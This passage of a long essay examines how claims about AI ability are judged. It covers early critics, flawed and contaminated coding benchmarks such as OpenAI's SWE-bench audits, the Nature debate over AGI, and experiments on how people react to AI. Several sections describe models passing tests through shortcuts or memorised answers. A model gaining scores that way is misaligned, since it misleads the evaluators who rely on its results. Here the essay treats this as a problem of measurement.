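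Bar-Hillel's demand was unusually specific. He offered to find printed Russian sentences that any proposed program for fully automatic translation would turn into gibberish or mistranslate. He also suggested building machines to help human translators instead of waiting for full automation.

Dreyfus extended the argument to thinking in general by denying that mental tasks lie on one scale from easy to hard. He sorted them by how much they depend on context. Rote memory and word-by-word translation don't depend on it. Logic and checkers have complete rules that a machine can work through. Chess and go also have complete rules, but too many possibilities to check them all. Understanding ordinary language or guessing a riddle requires a sense of what is relevant, which he thought no list of rules could supply. Early AI had succeeded at rote tasks and simple formal ones, and Dreyfus saw no reason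 to expect the same methods to work on the others.

A method that works for checkers can fail at chess, even though chess looks like a harder version of the same problem. If each player has about 30 legal moves, looking one move and one reply further ahead multiplies the number of positions by 900. Dreyfus concluded that a difference in degree becomes, in practice, a difference in kind.

An anthology on AI had stated that nobody had produced any evidence of an insurmountable hurdle between existing programs and human intelligence. Dreyfus rewrote the passage as if a fifteenth-century alchemist had written it about the search for the philosopher's stone. The alchemist could truthfully have said that nobody had proved him wrong. Dreyfus added that physicists did eventually turn lead into gold, but only after people had given up alchemy and studied the atomic nucleus. His objection was therefore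 to the method, and it allows that a different method could reach the goal.

Mitchell adds that people are poor judges of which part is hard. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers can match adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they can match a one-year-old at perception and movement, which is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than reasoning, so we do them effortlessly and don't notice how complicated they are. DeepMind's researchers called go one of the most challenging domains, and Gary Marcus replied that charades is easy for people but much harder for a machine. However, Mitchell's own list of the hardest things for machines included carrying on a conversation, and within two years ChatGPT was doing that with millions of people. The paradox is a good reason not to infer one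 ability from another, but it has not been a reliable guide to which ability machines will acquire next.

### Sub-problems that nobody had listed

Bar-Hillel could at least write down a sentence that the programs would get wrong. The software engineer Steve Newman argues in *The AI Progress Paradox* that often nobody can do this, because people can see the full extent of some problems only after solving part of them. Their estimate of the total work therefore grows as they make progress.

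Newman's main example is driving. He was writing sixteen years after the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a driverless car contest whose promising results started a multibillion-dollar race. Cars from Waymo and Cruise had since driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but Newman judged that they still weren't ready for general use. Engineers can't learn how a car handles windblown trash until it can stay in its lane, and the car can't cover enough miles to encounter many fire crews until it can handle trash. Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. One Cruise car drove into a construction site and stopped in wet concrete.

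Early progress can make a project seem closer to completion than it is. Suppose a project starts with a list of n sub-problems, and solving each one reveals r new ones on average. If r is less than 1, the expected total is n/(1 − r), which is 100 when n = 10 and r = 0.9. After the engineers solve the first ten, their list contains nine more, so they seem to be just over half finished when they have done a tenth of the work. If r is 1 or more, the list may never run out.

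Newman offers no way of estimating r, so his argument gives a reason to expect delay but no estimate of its length. The list of surprises in driving was evidently long, but Waymo has since handled enough of them to open paid driverless services in several American cities.

Newman applies the same reasoning to language models. He thinks that a few years before GPT-4, almost anyone would have said that a top score on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take, required substantial reasoning. GPT-4's result suggested to him that shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge were enough. He uses this to defend people accused of moving the goalposts, or changing the standard of success after a system has met it. He argues that they could not have known the old standard was incomplete until a machine met it.

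Newman also warned against treating many successes at similar tasks as evidence of broad ability. Nobody expects a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments to win the Tour de France. He thought that language models' successes were similarly narrow, because they were at tasks that needed no background information and that a qualified person could finish in a few minutes. His description of the tasks' length is out of date, since METR's later tests include self-contained software tasks that take people many hours. His point about background information has held up better, because most benchmarks still consist of tasks that a newcomer could start without knowing the workplace.

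### How a score can overstate ability

Test names encourage people to read too much into scores. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that the program understood. Mitchell finds the same habit in benchmark names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation". By 2021 the best systems had beaten the human scores on several of these tests, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. The tests covered only narrow versions of reading, and the human scores typically came from crowd workers recruited online.

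A system can also get the right answers through what Mitchell calls shortcuts, statistical patterns that happen to accompany the right answers in a particular set of questions. Bar-Hillel had already described one, in a translation program that chooses the writing sense of "pen" whenever "inkstand" is nearby. The program would translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly and "The inkstand was in the pen" incorrectly, so it would get full marks on a test made up of sentences like the first. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite a more recent medical case in which models kept answering accurately when key inputs were missing but became unstable after minor changes to the questions.

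Average accuracy also doesn't show whether readers can spot the errors. Some of Bar-Hillel's colleagues were willing to accept smooth, complete translations that were about 95% correct. He thought these were more dangerous than clumsy ones, because readers couldn't tell which sentences were wrong and might act on them.

Finally, a model may have seen the test and its answers during training, in which case it may do well without being able to solve a similar problem. Such exposure is hard to rule out for a model trained on much of the public internet, especially if the test comes from public software projects.

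### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified is such a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. For each problem, a model has to change the code to resolve a reported issue, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as a more reliable subset of an older benchmark because people had checked its problems.

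On 23 February 2026 OpenAI recommended that others stop using the benchmark. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. Another team checked every flagged problem. OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions.

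The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited problems, so it amounts to about 82 faulty ones, or 16% of the full 500. The other 362 problems may contain faults too, but o3 had been able to pass their tests.

These faults make models look worse than they are. If 16% of the problems are practically impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so models at 81% can gain only about three more points. Anyone who took the slow rise in scores as a sign that AI had stalled would have been misled by faults in the test.

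OpenAI's second complaint was contamination. Models had seen problems and solutions in training, which makes them look better than they are. The two faults also interact. If a test requires a detail that the problem description never mentions, a model that has seen the original solution may pass where a better programmer would fail, so adding back the 16% would not correct the scores.

OpenAI told developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and supposedly better benchmark. Less than five months later, it estimated that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken as well. According to NeuronFeed, the audit covered the 731 public tasks, so about 220 would be broken, and overly strict tests were again among the faults. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a software vendor's article, dates the audit to 8 July and says that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation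 and that the faults distort both successes and failures.

The audits give people reason to distrust scores, but they also reveal a problem with demanding harder tests. Broken problems are hard to solve, so they make up a larger share of the problems that models fail. This is why so many of the 138 problems that were difficult for o3 were faulty. A harder benchmark built by keeping only the problems current models can't solve will keep many of the broken ones, so low scores on it will be weaker evidence of what models can't do.

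### The dispute in *Nature* over AGI

Sceptics are usually accused of moving the goalposts further away, but in 2026 some accused enthusiasts of moving them closer.

In a *Nature* Comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) answer yes. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence, as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the university, they weigh the evidence in three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that current models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans ever reach the third.

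The best reply to critics who say AI can't be generally intelligent is that they judge it unfairly. They object that it makes things up, hasn't mastered every field or has made no revolutionary discovery, but most people wouldn't count as generally intelligent by these standards either.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered this in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He imagined an enormous table that lists a good reply to every possible question. The table would behave well without being intelligent, so what an answer shows depends partly on what we know about how it came about. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but not in a town full of people who make convincing imitations. Similarly, we know roughly what else a person who passes a biology exam can do, because we have met many such people, but a machine that passes may lack those other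 abilities. This justifies asking a machine for more evidence than we ask of a person, though not for abilities that no person has.

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and published a longer version in Marcus's newsletter. They argue that similar answers can come from different processes, and describe a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models usually gave confident ratings. A score based only on the ratings would not capture this difference in judgment. Their economic evidence is weaker because it comes from studies published between 2023 and 2025, which are of little use for judging the systems of 2026.

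Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments. They say this meaning stayed broadly stable for many years, until others recently replaced it with benchmark performance or economically useful work.

The older definitions only partly bear this out. The one that they cite as a standard comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined the intelligence Υ of an agent π as

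Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over all computable environments. This definition does make breadth central, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say. But it measures results rather than the process behind them. It also sets no threshold for AGI, so although it can rank two systems in principle, it can't be used to determine whether AGI has arrived.

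Other early uses were closer to Chen's. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) criticizes writers for using AGI and "human-level AI" interchangeably, and quotes a definition of AGI as a machine that can understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. The economic definition isn't new either. When Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, before it became popular, he already included systems that could take over wherever industry or the military would otherwise need human intelligence.

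Chen and colleagues therefore did not invent an easy standard, but theirs is easier than the one quoted in 2020. It covers "almost all" tasks instead of "any" task, and requires the ability to do them instead of the capacity to learn them. The second change matters more, because a model may do thousands of tasks after training on enormous amounts of data and still learn a new one much less efficiently than a person. They also apply their definition unevenly. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, noticed that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but say that expecting control of a body is biased towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post on the same article, objects that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", although the two terms need not mean the same thing.

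The meaning of AGI has also drifted the other way. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google as saying that many people now use the term for what he would call superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived by that standard. Joscha Bach, who like Ben Goertzel belonged to the community that first took up the term, still wants a system that learns better than a person from much less reading. Musser concludes that AI met some of the older definitions several years ago and doesn't yet meet others.

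Quattrociocchi and colleagues correctly say that Chen's standard is weaker than some earlier ones, but they are wrong that the field had a single settled standard. An announcement that AGI has or hasn't arrived is of little use without a definition of AGI.

### What the fallen barriers refute

The most common reply to the demand for a harder demonstration is that machines keep getting past the barriers critics name. Newman concedes that confident predictions that AI is far from doing something have a poor recent record, with AI doing it "like three days later".

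Some barriers lasted much longer. Bar-Hillel claimed in 1960 that no existing or imaginable program could work out the meaning of "pen" in his sentence. Language models did not do well on Winograd schemas, which depend on similar everyday knowledge, until 2019. In 1949 Warren Weaver, whose memorandum helped to start research on machine translation, had suggested that a program could work out a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel called this a fallacy because it works only for a reader who already knows about the world. He was right that a program needs this knowledge, but he thought a machine could not have it. Language models, which do look at the surrounding words, pick up much of it from the text they train on.

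Dreyfus made a similar mistake about hardware. He thought a different sort of computer was necessary, and he described it by quoting Claude Shannon's idea of a machine that works with patterns and vague similarities, and whose separate parts have no simple, easily described functions. A neural network fits that description rather well, but it runs on ordinary digital computers.

Systems have since done tasks that critics called impossible, which refutes those claims. These successes should also make critics less confident that another task is out of reach, especially when one general method solved the earlier tasks and the new task resembles them.

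Later successes don't refute the objection to the original inference. The dictionary programs of the 1950s did not develop into systems that understood the pen sentence, and neither did Deep Blue. Researchers built such systems decades later by a different method, so the people who had said that those early successes proved little about language were right. A model's success on a test also doesn't show that the test was a good one, since the model may have seen the answers or found a shortcut. Bar-Hillel's practical advice of 1960 was sound, even though the impossibility argument he gave for it turned out to be false.

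## The case that both reactions reflect the speaker

Herbert Simon and Hubert Dreyfus judged much the same few programs and reached opposite conclusions. Their disagreement may have reflected their backgrounds as well as the evidence. Simon had helped found the field whose future he was forecasting, while Dreyfus was a philosopher who rejected the idea that thinking consists of following rules. On the view that reactions to AI reflect the speaker, status, interest and habit explain them better than the results do.

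If that is right, people's reactions should change when something affects their own standing or interests, even if the machine's performance stays the same, and should change less when only the performance improves. Experiments can test both predictions, though psychologists usually run them on members of the public, who have less at stake than Simon or Dreyfus had.

### How reading about AI changes what people call human

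When AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, two Stanford researchers, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, noticed that people often sounded defensive and turned the conversation to what AI could not yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the researchers tried to explain this, starting from social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with other groups. People who compared themselves with animals pointed to language and reason as what set humans apart. If AI now seems able to use both, people could protect their sense of being special by changing which traits they count as human.

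Santoro and Monin published five studies in 2023, with a total of 5,111 participants. In Study 1, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on 20 attributes. The researchers thought AI shared ten of these with people, such as using language, using logic, recognising faces and doing computations. The other ten were distinctive of people, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. Respondents rated humans above AI on all 20, even on computation, which pocket calculators do better than people. But the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

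In Study 2, the main test, half of about 800 participants read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships higher. The researchers had also expected them to rate the shared attributes lower, but they didn't. As Santoro told Simmons, people did not call logic less central to human nature just because humans might no longer be the best at it.

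The remaining studies dealt with other explanations. Study 3 examined whether thinking about any nonhuman thing in human terms would have the same effect, and Study 4 examined whether participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In Study 5, the researchers dropped the article and simply mentioned that AI was advancing. Monin said the ratings of distinctive attributes rose every time.

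The researchers' summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives the direction of the shift but not its size. An experiment like Study 2, with about 400 people in each group, can reliably detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation, so a statistically significant result may still be small.

Santoro and Monin called their finding "the AI Effect", but AI researchers use that name for people's tendency to think less of a task once a machine can do it. The participants in these studies valued logic and language as much as before and gave more weight to love and humour. They were also rating what is essential to being human, and someone can think love is essential to that without thinking it has anything to do with intelligence. The pattern fits a person who responds to a new mathematical result by saying that the machine has never been in love, but not one who asks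 for a harder theorem.

The shift may not even require a sense of threat. A person who has just read about trees may compare humans with plants, while one who has just read about AI may compare them with machines. Different human traits stand out in each comparison, just as a Norwegian describes Norway differently to a Swede than to a Brazilian.

Santoro and Monin ran these studies in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In the SPSP summary, they ask whether people who now use these tools regularly still feel threatened by them.

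### Robots and the value of human agency

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, published in *BMC Psychology* in 2025, reports a different pattern from three experiments in China with 920 participants in total. The experiments concern agency, the capacity to think and act, including planning and communication. Psychologists contrast agency with experience, the capacity to feel.

In Experiment 1, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of agency. Another 80 read that robots were still in their infancy, with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as an example, and 80 read nothing. Everyone then rated seven abilities on a scale from 1, "more essential for robots", to 7, "more essential for humans". The average rating was 4.65 among those who read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who read nothing and 5.20 among those who read about primitive robots.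 The two groups of readers differed by 0.59 standard deviations, which is moderate by the usual standards of psychology. Ratings did not differ significantly between people who read about primitive robots and people who read nothing.

Experiment 2 had 350 participants and added questions about "distinctiveness threat", the feeling that the line between people and machines is blurring. People who read about capable robots felt more of it (5.10 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale) and again rated agency lower, but their ratings of experience did not change. Distinctiveness threat statistically accounted for part of the drop in agency ratings, though this indirect effect was small (−0.08, confidence interval −0.18 to −0.01).

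In Experiment 3, the researchers manipulated the threat directly to test whether it caused the drop. All 330 participants read about advances in robots. Some then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to establish humanlike agency, while others read that it was not, because the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different. The first text lowered ratings of agency compared with the second, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation (p = 0.034).

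So the Chinese participants rated the ability that robots had acquired as less important and did not change their view of feelings, whereas Santoro and Monin's participants rated feelings as more important and did not change their view of the shared attributes. *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* attributes the difference to the study materials. Santoro and Monin's shared attributes included computation and detecting sounds, which people have long associated with machines, so reading about AI may have had little further effect on those ratings. Everyone in the Chinese Experiment 2 read about some kind of robot, which may have raised the importance of feelings in both groups. Culture could also matter, since all the participants were Chinese.

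The rating scale also allows a simpler explanation. Participants rated whether an ability is more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who has just learned that ChatGPT can plan may move their rating towards robots because they now think planning matters a great deal for robots, while valuing human planning as much as before. Even the lowest average, 4.65, was on the human side of the midpoint. The text in Experiment 3 that reduced the threat also included the argument that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms, and participants may have found it persuasive. Critics of AI make the same argument when they ask for a harder demonstration.

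These experiments also count against the claim that results hardly matter. People changed their views when given a description of a strong machine, but not when given a description of a weak one.

### The same work under two labels

Experiments that change only the stated author of a piece of work are a cleaner test, because any difference in the ratings has to come from what people believe about the author.

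In March 2023, researchers gave each of 1,342 Americans one of six poems written by ChatGPT. They told some readers, chosen at random, that ChatGPT had written the poem, and told the others that a poet had. Readers who were told it was by ChatGPT rated it lower for enjoyment, creativity and quality. In a follow-up with 2,755 readers and a mixture of poems and prose, the difference was clear only for enjoyment. In another, with 2,753 readers and short stories, it appeared on all three measures again. The researchers also asked these readers how much effort the story seemed to have taken and how authentic it was, and the answers to either question could statistically account for the lower ratings.

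A label can also affect how people see the work next to it. In one experiment from *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), 789 people rated the same two paintings, with either both labelled as human-made or one labelled as AI-made. The researchers report that seeing art labelled as AI-made can raise people's ratings of human creativity. People also infer who made a work from how good they think it is. According to *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people who love a piece of AI-generated art think that a human made it.

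A reader who applies the same prejudice to a research result will find it less impressive once she learns that a machine produced it. With poems, some of this reaction is reasonable. Many people read a poem partly as a record of somebody's experience, so they may enjoy it less when they learn from the label that there was no such experience. That is a poor reason to rate the poem's quality lower, and it doesn't apply to a proof, which is equally valid whoever wrote it. The experiments with poems and paintings therefore can't show how much of the prejudice carries over to mathematics or software, where people can check the work itself.

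### A poll on what counts as AI

A national poll comes closer to the original AI effect. Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson (2024), in *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,527 American adults which technologies they considered AI.

| Technology | Share who call it AI |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | 61% |
| Virtual assistants | 60% |
| Humanoid robots that can hold a conversation | 58% |
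| Spelling and grammar checkers | 39% |
| Language translation tools | 38% |
| Navigation apps | 31% |

Gustafson and colleagues conclude that people stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. For example, fewer than two in five respondents called machine translation AI, even though it was one of the great hopes of the 1950s.

However, the poll can't show that anybody changed their mind, because XandY, the research firm behind it, collected the answers over just four days in November 2023 and published them in December 2024. Showing a change would require an earlier survey in which more people said yes to the same question. Perhaps most Americans never thought of a route planner as AI. Familiarity also can't be the whole explanation, because virtual assistants had been on people's phones for more than a decade and 60% of respondents still called them AI. People may go by whether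 a device talks, or by whether its maker advertises it as AI.

### When a machine lowers people's view of people

Kim and McGill found, in *AI-induced dehumanization*, that people sometimes think less of other people after encountering an impressive machine. This suggests that AI does not always make people defend what is special about humans, because that reaction should lead them to think more highly of others.

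Kim and McGill suggest that when a machine shows social and emotional abilities, people attribute a humanlike mind to it and then think of people and machines as more alike. In their account, people still rate the machine as less human than a person, so their judgment of people moves down towards their judgment of the machine. Psychologists call this assimilation, as opposed to contrast, in which a comparison makes two things seem further apart.

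*How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, a summary from the London School of Economics, reports that people who had watched robots do things like dancing were more willing to support replacing workers' meals with shakes or housing them in capsule dormitories. People who had encountered an emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating their employees. But when the robots had extreme abilities that no human has, participants saw real people as more human. In a further study, a machine with high cognitive ability alone seemed less like a mind, and the dehumanising effect weakened.

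This partly reconciles Kim and McGill with Santoro and Monin, whose article described what AI could do but not how friendly it was. It also means the reaction depends on the machine. The same group of people may defend human uniqueness after seeing a machine do a superhuman calculation, and lose some respect for human workers after a charming conversation with one. Someone who thinks of employees as rather like machines probably finds it easier to imagine replacing them, though neither response is quite an automation claim.

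Status threat doesn't reliably make people hostile either. In a dissertation at the University of Würzburg, Andrea Grundke had 104 people work with a small robot called NAO, then repeated the experiment online with 589 people and a simulated AI. As she expected, people felt their status was threatened when the machine could do job-relevant tasks better than humans. But those who felt more threatened were *more* willing to interact with it, and perceived usefulness predicted their willingness better than perceived threat did.

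Some evidence suggests that the quality of a demonstration also affects how people react. *I saw it on YouTube* (Küster, 2020) found that seeing advanced robots significantly influenced people's attitudes towards future AI, so viewers were not simply repeating an opinion they already had.

Most of these experiments concern people who play down machines. Research on anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human, offers an explanation for the opposite error, the ELIZA effect. *Position* (2024), a paper urging researchers to stop making unscientific claims about AGI, summarises this research. Knowledge of ourselves comes to mind most easily, so we use it to explain things we don't understand. We also want to feel competent, and treating an opaque system like a person gives us a quick way to predict what it will do. The paper argues that these pressures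 affect AI experts as well as laypeople, since experts also have strong incentives to master the technology.

That seems likely, but opacity can't explain the forecasts of someone like Simon, who knew exactly how his programs worked. For people who speak about AI professionally, what they stand to gain or lose may explain more than general human psychology does.

### Promises that attract money and allies

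Sociologists of expectations study how promises about a technology affect people before anyone knows whether they will come true. Suppose a company promises that a technology will soon do something valuable. Investors who believe the promise fund the company, and researchers who believe it come to work there. Rivals join in because they are afraid of missing out. All of them have a reason to repeat the promise, and they organise their work around it, so other ways of developing the technology get less money and attention. The promise therefore influences what people build, whether or not it was accurate.

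A forecast of imminent automation, unlike a weather forecast, can affect the outcome it predicts. If enough executives believe that AI will soon write most software, they will pay for better coding models and for tools that connect the models to their own systems, which makes the forecast more likely to come true. This effect has limits. High hopes drew many people into machine translation in the 1950s, but the automatic translation they expected did not arrive.

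Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the theory to AGI. Ordinary hype is short-lived because people expect a product and are disappointed if it doesn't arrive. He uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite time in the future, which nobody can check now. Such a promise lasts because it is unclear what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will arrive and how it will produce value. He contrasts broad technologies with narrow ones such as insulin. An insulin that doesn't work has plainly failed, but a company that promises something broad can revise its account of what it promised. The shifting meaning of AGI makes this easier.

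Venture capital fits this pattern. Venture investors fund companies that are not yet profitable, hoping that a few will grow enormously. A vague promise to replace whole industries suits them better than a precise promise of modest savings, because each investor can read their own hopes into it. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that talk of existential risk can also attract investors by presenting a risky investment as a moral duty.

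His paper is theoretical and draws on selected statements and documents from industry leaders. It can show that some of them talk this way, but not how often they do or how much investment resulted. He also assumes much of what is in dispute. Hype is the obvious explanation for the investment if AGI isn't technically feasible, as he suggests, but if it is, investors may also have responded to what the systems could do. Many current forecasts are easier to check than the ones he describes. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks can fall short of a trend within months, as Simon's chess forecast fell short within ten years.

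Warnings about risk don't always help a company go faster, either. Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown would hurt Anthropic in some ways if others took it up. It might also help the company by strengthening its reputation for caution or reducing support for compulsory rules. If a company's interests could explain either choice, they don't explain why someone made one rather than the other.

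### Words that support both reactions

Companies and researchers can also create expectations without making a forecast. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) begins with the field's name, "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy coined in 1955 as a provocative label to attract attention and funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The name also distinguished his plans from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, an overlapping field.

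Many of the field's technical terms also have a familiar, much broader meaning. LaCroix and colleagues call it "glosslighting" when people use such a term in a way that suggests the familiar meaning but can fall back on the technical one if somebody objects. Their best example is a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, a technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'". But its title states that the technique elicits reasoning in large language models, with no quotation marks around "reasoning". A reader who sees only the title may conclude that machines can now do any job that requires reasoning, and the researchers can truthfully reply that they never claimed this.

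LaCroix and colleagues argue that the more exciting word spreads because institutions reward it, whatever each speaker intends. They do not accuse the people who use it of trying to deceive. A researcher may sincerely believe that the word is appropriate.

Critics can exploit the same ambiguity, although the paper is not about them. A critic may say that a model that solved a problem isn't *really* reasoning, in the rich everyday sense of the word. The same critic may then judge reasoning by answers alone and cite a failed puzzle as proof that models can't reason. No result could count against someone who changes standards this way.

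Critics have interests of their own. A well-known sceptic has readers, speaking invitations and a record to defend, and conceding a point could put these at risk. Scholars in the sociology of expectations have interests too. Belsunces Gonçalves presents his paper as a contribution to hype studies, a new field that held its first conference at his own university in September 2025, and people building a new field need its subject to be important. Companies with a product to sell and critics with a reputation to protect also overlap. Sasha Luccioni, one of the three authors who criticise the industry's language, gives her affiliation as Hugging Face, an AI company.

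### What would measure the press

Journalists can gain from both reactions. A story about machines replacing lawyers attracts readers, and so does one about a machine that invents court cases. LaCroix and colleagues quote two headlines about "hallucinations", the usual word for a language model's false statements. According to one, the head of Anthropic claims that models hallucinate less than humans. According to the other, AI is getting more powerful but its hallucinations are getting worse. Both use a word from psychiatry, which makes the model sound more like a person.

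Two headlines and the famous 1958 report on the perceptron can illustrate a habit, but they can't show how common it is. A useful measurement would start with a list of AI releases and a set of outlets, both chosen before anyone reads the coverage. Coders who don't know what the researchers expect would then record each article's automation claims, its demands for harder tasks, and who made them. Two people would need to code each article separately to check that the categories are clear enough for them to agree. Classifying articles only as positive or negative would not be enough, because an article that predicts mass unemployment is negative in tone but makes a very large claim about what AI can do.

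To test whether the speaker matters more than the result, researchers would also have to follow the same people across several releases. Habit is a good explanation if a commentator makes the same demand after a minor update and after a major advance, but not if the demands change with the results. Neither the experiments above nor the XandY poll tracks both reactions over time.

### Why a motive does not make a claim false

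Suppose a company announces that its new model will soon automate accountancy. How much the announcement should change a listener's mind depends on how likely the company would have been to make it if it were false:

odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim | true) / P(claim | false)

Suppose the listener initially thinks the claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the company would make the announcement 90% of the time when the claim was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the announcement multiplies those odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to only about 27%. If the company would make the announcement equally often either way, the probability stays at 20% rather than falling to zero. A strong motive to make the announcement weakens it as evidence, but doesn't change what else the listener knows about accountancy and the model.

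Likewise, if a critic would ask for a harder demonstration after any result, the demand is not evidence of how good a particular result was, though the harder task may still be the right one to ask for.

Dreyfus wanted to avoid embarrassment when he defended his sentence about amateur chess, but he was right about it. OpenAI also had an interest in blaming SWE-bench Verified for its models' failures, but another programmer can check whether the tests reject working solutions by running them.

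A company's admission that hurts its own interests deserves more trust than its praise for its products, because a company is less likely to make a false claim that hurts it. OpenAI's withdrawal of its recommendation for SWE-Bench Pro is an example of such an admission.

Interests matter most where outsiders can't examine the evidence, as with METR's redacted report on Anthropic. Readers have to rely on METR's judgment of material they can't see, so they can reasonably ask who paid for the investigation, who chose the redactions and whether METR needs Anthropic's permission to investigate again.

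## When a new demand is fair and when it is an evasion

A critic who asks for something harder after a machine has met the old standard may have learned from its success that the standard was too low, or may be protecting a conclusion that no result could change. The experiments on status protection can't distinguish these cases, because someone who feels threatened by a machine may still be right about a test. Judging the new demand requires asking why the critic raised the standard and what result the critic would accept.

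### What a machine's success teaches about a task

Moving the goalposts can be useful, as Togelius argued in *A very short history of some times we solved AI* (2020). His essay parodies the excitement over six results, from the Logic Theorist in 1956 to the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and its paragraph on GPT-3 repeats the one on its predecessor, GPT-2, word for word. But Togelius also thinks each result deserved attention because it taught people something about the task. Deep Blue's win, for example, showed that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence.

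Concluding that a task doesn't require intelligence because a machine has done it assumes that the machine isn't intelligent. The assumption was safe for Deep Blue, because its engineers knew how it chose its moves. Nobody understood GPT-3 nearly so well, so one could conclude either that writing coherent text doesn't require general intelligence, as Togelius did, or that GPT-3 had some of it. A critic who makes the assumption about every machine will always conclude that the task was easier than it looked. Togelius doubts that even people have general intelligence. He thinks they have a collection of strategies for the problems they usually meet. On his view, it makes little sense to ask for a demonstration of general intelligence, though one can still ask whether a machine can do a particular job.

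In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) gives a better reason for discounting a success. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could presumably have learned many other things the same way. A chess program may instead owe its skill to its programmers. According to Chollet, people who complain about the AI effect confuse the programmers' intelligence with the program it produced.

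François Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. His extreme example is a table that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game and still be useless for anything else. A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could only play a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release.

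Chollet's argument implies that critics should next ask for success at many unfamiliar tasks, with limits on built-in knowledge and practice. It also implies that a good test becomes less useful once developers know what is in it and can practise on it. Critics may then need a new test even if nobody has learned anything about intelligence.

Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when skill is all anyone wants. If a company claims only that its program can read invoices, asking whether the program could learn chess is irrelevant. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) reads Turing's test as a test of normal human intelligence, which a machine can pass only if it makes the kinds of mistakes that normal people make. That is a reasonable demand of a model of the human mind, but not of bookkeeping software, which should make as few mistakes as possible.

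### Neptune and the epicycles

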